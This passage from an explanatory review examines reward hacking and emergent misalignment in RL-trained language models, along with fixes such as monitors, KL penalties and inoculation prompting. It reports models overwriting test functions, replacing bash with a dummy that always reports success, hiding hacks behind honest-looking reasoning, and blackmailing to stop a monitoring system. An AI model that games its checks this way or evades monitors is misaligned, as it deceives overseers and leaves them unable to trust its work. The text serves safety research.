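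An outsider who sees only one model can't tell whether its behavior is a stable result of the training recipe or a fluke of the random seed. Developers could disclose how many runs they made, whether the seeds changed the order of the data as well as the starting weights, and how the unreleased models behaved. For the largest models there may be only one full run, but developers could still repeat the last stage of training with a few different seeds.

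Unreleased comparison runs may be the most useful thing for developers to disclose. They often choose a training recipe by training small models with one setting changed, and some of these runs may already show whether a failure depends on the reward, the data or the starting weights. Google's explanation of the silent hacking relied on two such runs, which outsiders could not have examined by testing the released model.

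## What fixes work, and what they reveal about the cause

Google could explain its model's silent hacking because it had a second run without the accidental penalty. Any trial of a fix can give a similar comparison if developers change one thing and keep the rest the same. But several fixes may work for the same failure, so the success of one doesn't show that it acted on the only cause, or even the main one.

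Reward hacking is a useful test case because both dangers are visible in it. A faulty reward reinforces hacking, and the learner's generalisation determines whether a model that hacks also misbehaves elsewhere. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each answer, but an answer could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. It hacked in about 79% after training with this loophole open, and in roughly 0% after training with it closed.

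Hacking in this setting therefore has a cause in the world. Yet *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a fix that changes neither the reward nor the environment. During training, it penalises the model if its word-by-word predictions on the prompt drift from the original model's, but lets its answers change. On three other hacking tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. An engineer who tried only this penalty might conclude that the learner caused the hacking and never look for the loophole.

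### Making hacks unprofitable

Developers often can't close a loophole because they haven't found it, but they may be able to recognise hacks when they happen. *Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using a monitor that flags suspicious answers. One subtracts a penalty from the reward for flagged answers, and the other discards those answers so that the model learns nothing from them.

With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Discarding was slightly worse because some answers solved the problem correctly and also replaced the test function. The monitor did not flag these answers, so training still rewarded replacing the function.

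A penalty can fail if the monitor misses too many hacks. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2, a hack earns 1, and the penalty for a detected hack is also 1. If the monitor catches 70% of hacks, the average hack earns 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. This is still more than an honest attempt earns, so training continues to favour hacking. Catching more than 80% of hacks would reverse this, and so would raising the penalty above about 1.14. *Steering RL Training* reports a similar failure, though in only one or two runs.

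The monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how much hacking remained. When the researchers deliberately made a perfect monitor wrong 10% of the time, one of three runs with the penalty learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate during training, but hacking stayed at 0% when it was used with the same penalty. The classifier may have detected early signs of hacking that the more accurate monitor missed.

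### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave much more widely. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training data, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov summarise the result as strong and consistent misalignment across all the team's evaluations, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors.

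MacDiarmid's team found three remedies for this wider misbehaviour:

- **Preventing the hacks.** This changes the environment or the reward.
- **More varied safety training.** This changes the data, by adding a wider range of situations in which the model has to behave well.
- **Inoculation prompting.** During training, the prompt says that hacking is acceptable. The loophole stays open and the model still earns reward for using it.

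Preventing the hacks is the most direct remedy, but it removes the hacking and its consequences together. With inoculation, the model still hacks in training but misbehaves less elsewhere, so the spread of misbehavior must depend on what the model learns from being rewarded for a hack, not just on the hack itself.

The odds formula gives a rough illustration. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1:20 for "cheat whenever cheating is rewarded" over "do what the instructions allow". If a hack is 50 times more likely under the first hypothesis, one rewarded hack moves the odds to 2.5:1. If the prompt allows the hack, both hypotheses predict it equally well, and the odds stay at 1:20. By the definitions used here, inoculation is a world-side fix, because it changes only the prompts. But it works only if the learner's generalisation depends on the prompt.

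In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested these ideas on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. They also became more likely to blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Repairing the environment prevented this increase. So did an inoculation prompt, although the inoculated models still hacked.

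They then tried to put the same message into the model beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

After reinforcement learning, however, it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. On an average of ten measures, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents also made the model learn to hack sooner.

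The method did change how models generalised in a separate experiment, where Jose and Stastny used documents that linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents judged actions that way more often after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character that pretraining has built up from far more text.

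This fix was tried on only one model in one environment, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might work, so its failure doesn't rule out the model's prior as a cause of the spread. The failure does show that asking a model what it thinks about hacking is a poor way to check whether its prior has changed as intended.

### Reproductions on open models

Wider misbehaviour has been less consistent in other open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result with two OLMo and two gpt-oss models. When the prompt described three possible hacks, all four models learned to use them, even though the prompt also told them not to.

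Most of the misbehaviour appeared in two tests, one about framing a colleague and one about disrupting a monitoring system. For instance, OLMo-32B framed the colleague in 27% of cases but gave misaligned answers to only 1.2% of the general questions used in earlier work on emergent misalignment. In runs that used synthetic documents instead of hints in the prompt, one OLMo-7B model framed the colleague 65% of the time. But OLMo-7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a comparison run without loopholes, so reward hacking may not explain all of its behaviour.

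Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of programming environments and found almost no misbehaviour beyond hacking. Both models discovered hacks without being told that any existed, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before using one. Both also hacked more often in some new environments. Yet they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misalignment, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training.

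The four sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Models | How they learned about the hacks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompt or documents | Strong and consistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt, in some runs with documents too | Clear, unless prevented |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo, gpt-oss | Prompt or documents | In some models and tests |
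| Yudelson and Ivanov | gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5 | Trial and error | Almost none |

Describing the hacks in words may matter. A description might lead a model to treat them all as examples of cheating, whereas a model that discovers them one at a time might learn only a collection of tricks. But in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, gpt-oss-120b showed little wider misbehaviour even when the prompt described the hacks, so the choice of model probably matters too.

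Yudelson and Ivanov found that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples, so neither model is immune. Models may still differ in how they generalise from hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after similar fine-tuning on some exploits, gpt-oss models used new exploits more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

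Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one because the originals sometimes counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned. Their tests also found only a 4-point increase in misalignment after OLMo-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code, the classic cause of emergent misalignment, so even a strong effect might look small with that model and those tests.

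To find out which differences matter, researchers could train Llama in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments and gpt-oss-120b in Jose and Stastny's, then run the same tests on all the models. This would help show whether misbehaviour depends on the model or the environment.

### Does inoculation remove the problem or hide it?

The evidence on inoculation is also mixed. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from it. In *Steering RL Training*, where the aim was to stop the hacking itself from carrying over into use, some inoculated runs rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost as much as before. But in *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked nearly 100% of the time with an inoculation prompt and almost never without it.

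*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) offers a simple theory of why inoculation prompting works. Training moves a model's behaviour towards the behaviour shown in the training answers, by an amount roughly proportional to the gap between the two. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for playfulness and the model normally scores 20, a gap of 60. If a prompt asking for playful answers raises the model's score to 70, the gap is 10, so training changes the model much less. If the prompt raises its score to 90, training should make the model less playful. Wichers and colleagues found a case of this reversal in GPT-4.1 mini.

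Part of the prompt's benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt, whatever its content, because the model ties what it learns to that prompt. Africa and Holmes cite evidence for this in their work on a modified form of inoculation. They also cite evidence that meaningless prompts work poorly, so the content must matter too. A trial of inoculation needs a comparison run with a neutral prompt to separate the two effects.

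Either way, the model still learns the bad behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that inoculated models misbehaved again when a system prompt called them evil. *Conditional misalignment* reports that even harmless prompts can have the same effect. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so almost every time with the training prompt. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

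Other changes to the data can hide a problem in the same way. When GPT-4o's training examples were 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With a system prompt instructing it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code was more effective, but did not fully remove the problem.

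Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, try to make the hidden behaviour harder to reach. They train a new token to stand for the bad behaviour, use it in place of the English prompt, and remove it from the model before release. In one test, they trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports. After ordinary inoculation with some good examples mixed in, 32% of its answers were misaligned when a user typed the English prompt, compared with 0.1% when the new token was used for inoculation. But the method failed for flattery and harassment, and attackers with access to the weights could partly recover the behaviour in two of the three models.

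Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without removing it. Hiding it may still be useful. Anthropic used ordinary inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. But a good score on standard tests after such a fix doesn't show that the underlying tendency has gone, so developers also need to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data.

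### Flawed environments and good examples

The hacks so far have mostly involved programming tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses four "vulnerability games" with different kinds of loophole. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes them:

- Requests written in one style reward safe behaviour, while those in another style reward unsafe behaviour.
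- A model reports whether its own answers are correct, and audits are rare.
- A summary earns reward for sharing words with a reference text, however badly it reads.
- A model submits its work in a file that also contains its score, which it can edit.

Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. In some cases, their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who tracked only ordinary performance would have missed the problem. IBM's article describes the exploits as broadly transferable skills, but the paper's abstract says they transfer in "structured but limited ways", which fits better with the uneven results on open models.

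Pin-Yu Chen, the IBM researcher who led the work, recommends designing better training environments, which would remove the reward for these exploits. But the limited transfer suggests that repairing one environment won't predictably change what a model does in another, because that depends on how the model generalises.

Good behaviour can spread between tasks too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1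 percentage points.

In another run, all the new conversations were about health, yet the model became less likely to hack impossible programming tasks. Its score on that test rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher is better. A shortage of health conversations is not a plausible cause of the hacking. The fix worked because the model generalized from health to programming, and the programming rewards could still have been faulty.

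The mixed-subject conversations alone were not enough to produce the improvement. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given some of the same protection.

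### Features that a network has learned but doesn't use

Image classifiers provide an older example of two fixes that act in different places. In 2020, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied networks that do well on average but badly on rare groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. One fix is to give these pictures more weight. If 95 of every 100 waterbirds are on water, counting each of the other five 19 times gives both groups the same total weight. If developers do the same for landbirds, the background no longer predicts the type of bird in the weighted data.

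Sagawa's team used a related method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. They found that it did little for large networks that had fitted every training picture, unless they also penalised large weights strongly or stopped training early. A change to the data therefore worked well only with a change to the learner.

Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments with duplicated pictures suggest a reason. Counting a picture 19 times is the same as adding 18 copies. In a linear classifier, this can correct the bias from seeing one group more often, but not the bias from favouring small weights.

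In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues took a trained network and refitted only its last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into an answer. They used a small set of pictures in which the background didn't predict the kind of bird. This often worked as well as much more complicated methods. Since the earlier layers hadn't changed, they must already have contained the information needed to recognise the bird, but the last layer had given it too little weight.

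The Qwen model that worked out the right answer to a math problem and then chose option A had a similar fault. In such cases, developers may be able to correct how a model uses its knowledge without retraining it from scratch. If refitting the last layer fails, the intended feature may be missing, and the network may need different data or more pretraining.

Refitting a network's last layer on balanced pictures changes both the data and the part of the network that trains, so its success doesn't show whether the original fault came from the data or the learner. Developers could refit the last layer again on the original, unbalanced pictures. If the network went back to using the background, the balanced pictures were responsible for the improvement. If it kept using the bird, the new training procedure was probably enough on its own.

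### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose developers blame the data for a classifier's reliance on backgrounds, and balance the backgrounds. The network may then rely on another easy cue, such as a photographer's signature. If the signature matches the right answer in 90% of the pictures with each background, the network will score 90% on every background. The problem will appear solved until someone uses the classifier on pictures without signatures.

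Yudelson and Ivanov built programming tasks with many tests that a model couldn't overwrite, so that no single trick would work on all of them. Eventually gpt-oss-120b replaced bash, the program that ran the tests, with a dummy that always reported success. Closing each loophole as it appears can become an endless task if the learner readily finds new ones.

When several repairs in a row each lead to a new shortcut, it makes sense to look for a change that affects many shortcuts at once. This might be a different learner, such as a network with another activation function, or training that rewards good behaviour more broadly. Developers would still need a test without the remaining easy cues to know whether the change had worked.

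The opposite mistake is to change the learner while the reward still pays for the hack. A common change is to penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour. The formula for this penalty, given earlier, implies that the best possible result satisfies

final odds of hacking = original odds × exp(reward advantage / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model hacks once for every 1,000 honest attempts, and a hack earns 0.2 more than honest work. With β at 0.02, the odds are multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model ends up hacking 22 times for every honest attempt. With β at 0.1, they are multiplied by only 7.4, and hacking stays below 1%.

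The stronger penalty limits genuine improvements as much as hacks. A better way of solving problems that also earned 0.2 more would gain only the same factor of 7.4. The penalty on prompts alone, which matched or improved accuracy on the real task, may have an advantage here.

A penalty can also hide the problem. Golechha and colleagues found that most of their models learned to hack at penalty strengths between 0 and 0.02. In the two OLMo models they compared, the stronger penalty made the written reasoning less honest. The models wrote as if they were solving the problem, then hacked. This result comes from only a few runs, but it suggests that a poorly chosen fix could leave the hack in place and give developers less evidence of it.

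Instructions against hacking don't solve this either. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added prompts that described hacking as unsafe and completely unacceptable. The model briefly hacked less, then returned to its previous rate, because hacking still earned more reward. Its reasoning never mentioned the new instructions.

A small trial can help developers avoid both mistakes. They could train a model with the loophole open and with it closed, each with and without the proposed change to the learner. In *Steering RL Training*, each run took about three hours on four GPUs, so three runs of each combination would take about 144 GPU hours. Three runs would miss small differences, but most runs in that paper either learned to hack often or hardly hacked. If closing the loophole stops the hacking with either learner, and the new learner helps only a little while the loophole is open,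 the developers should repair the environment first.
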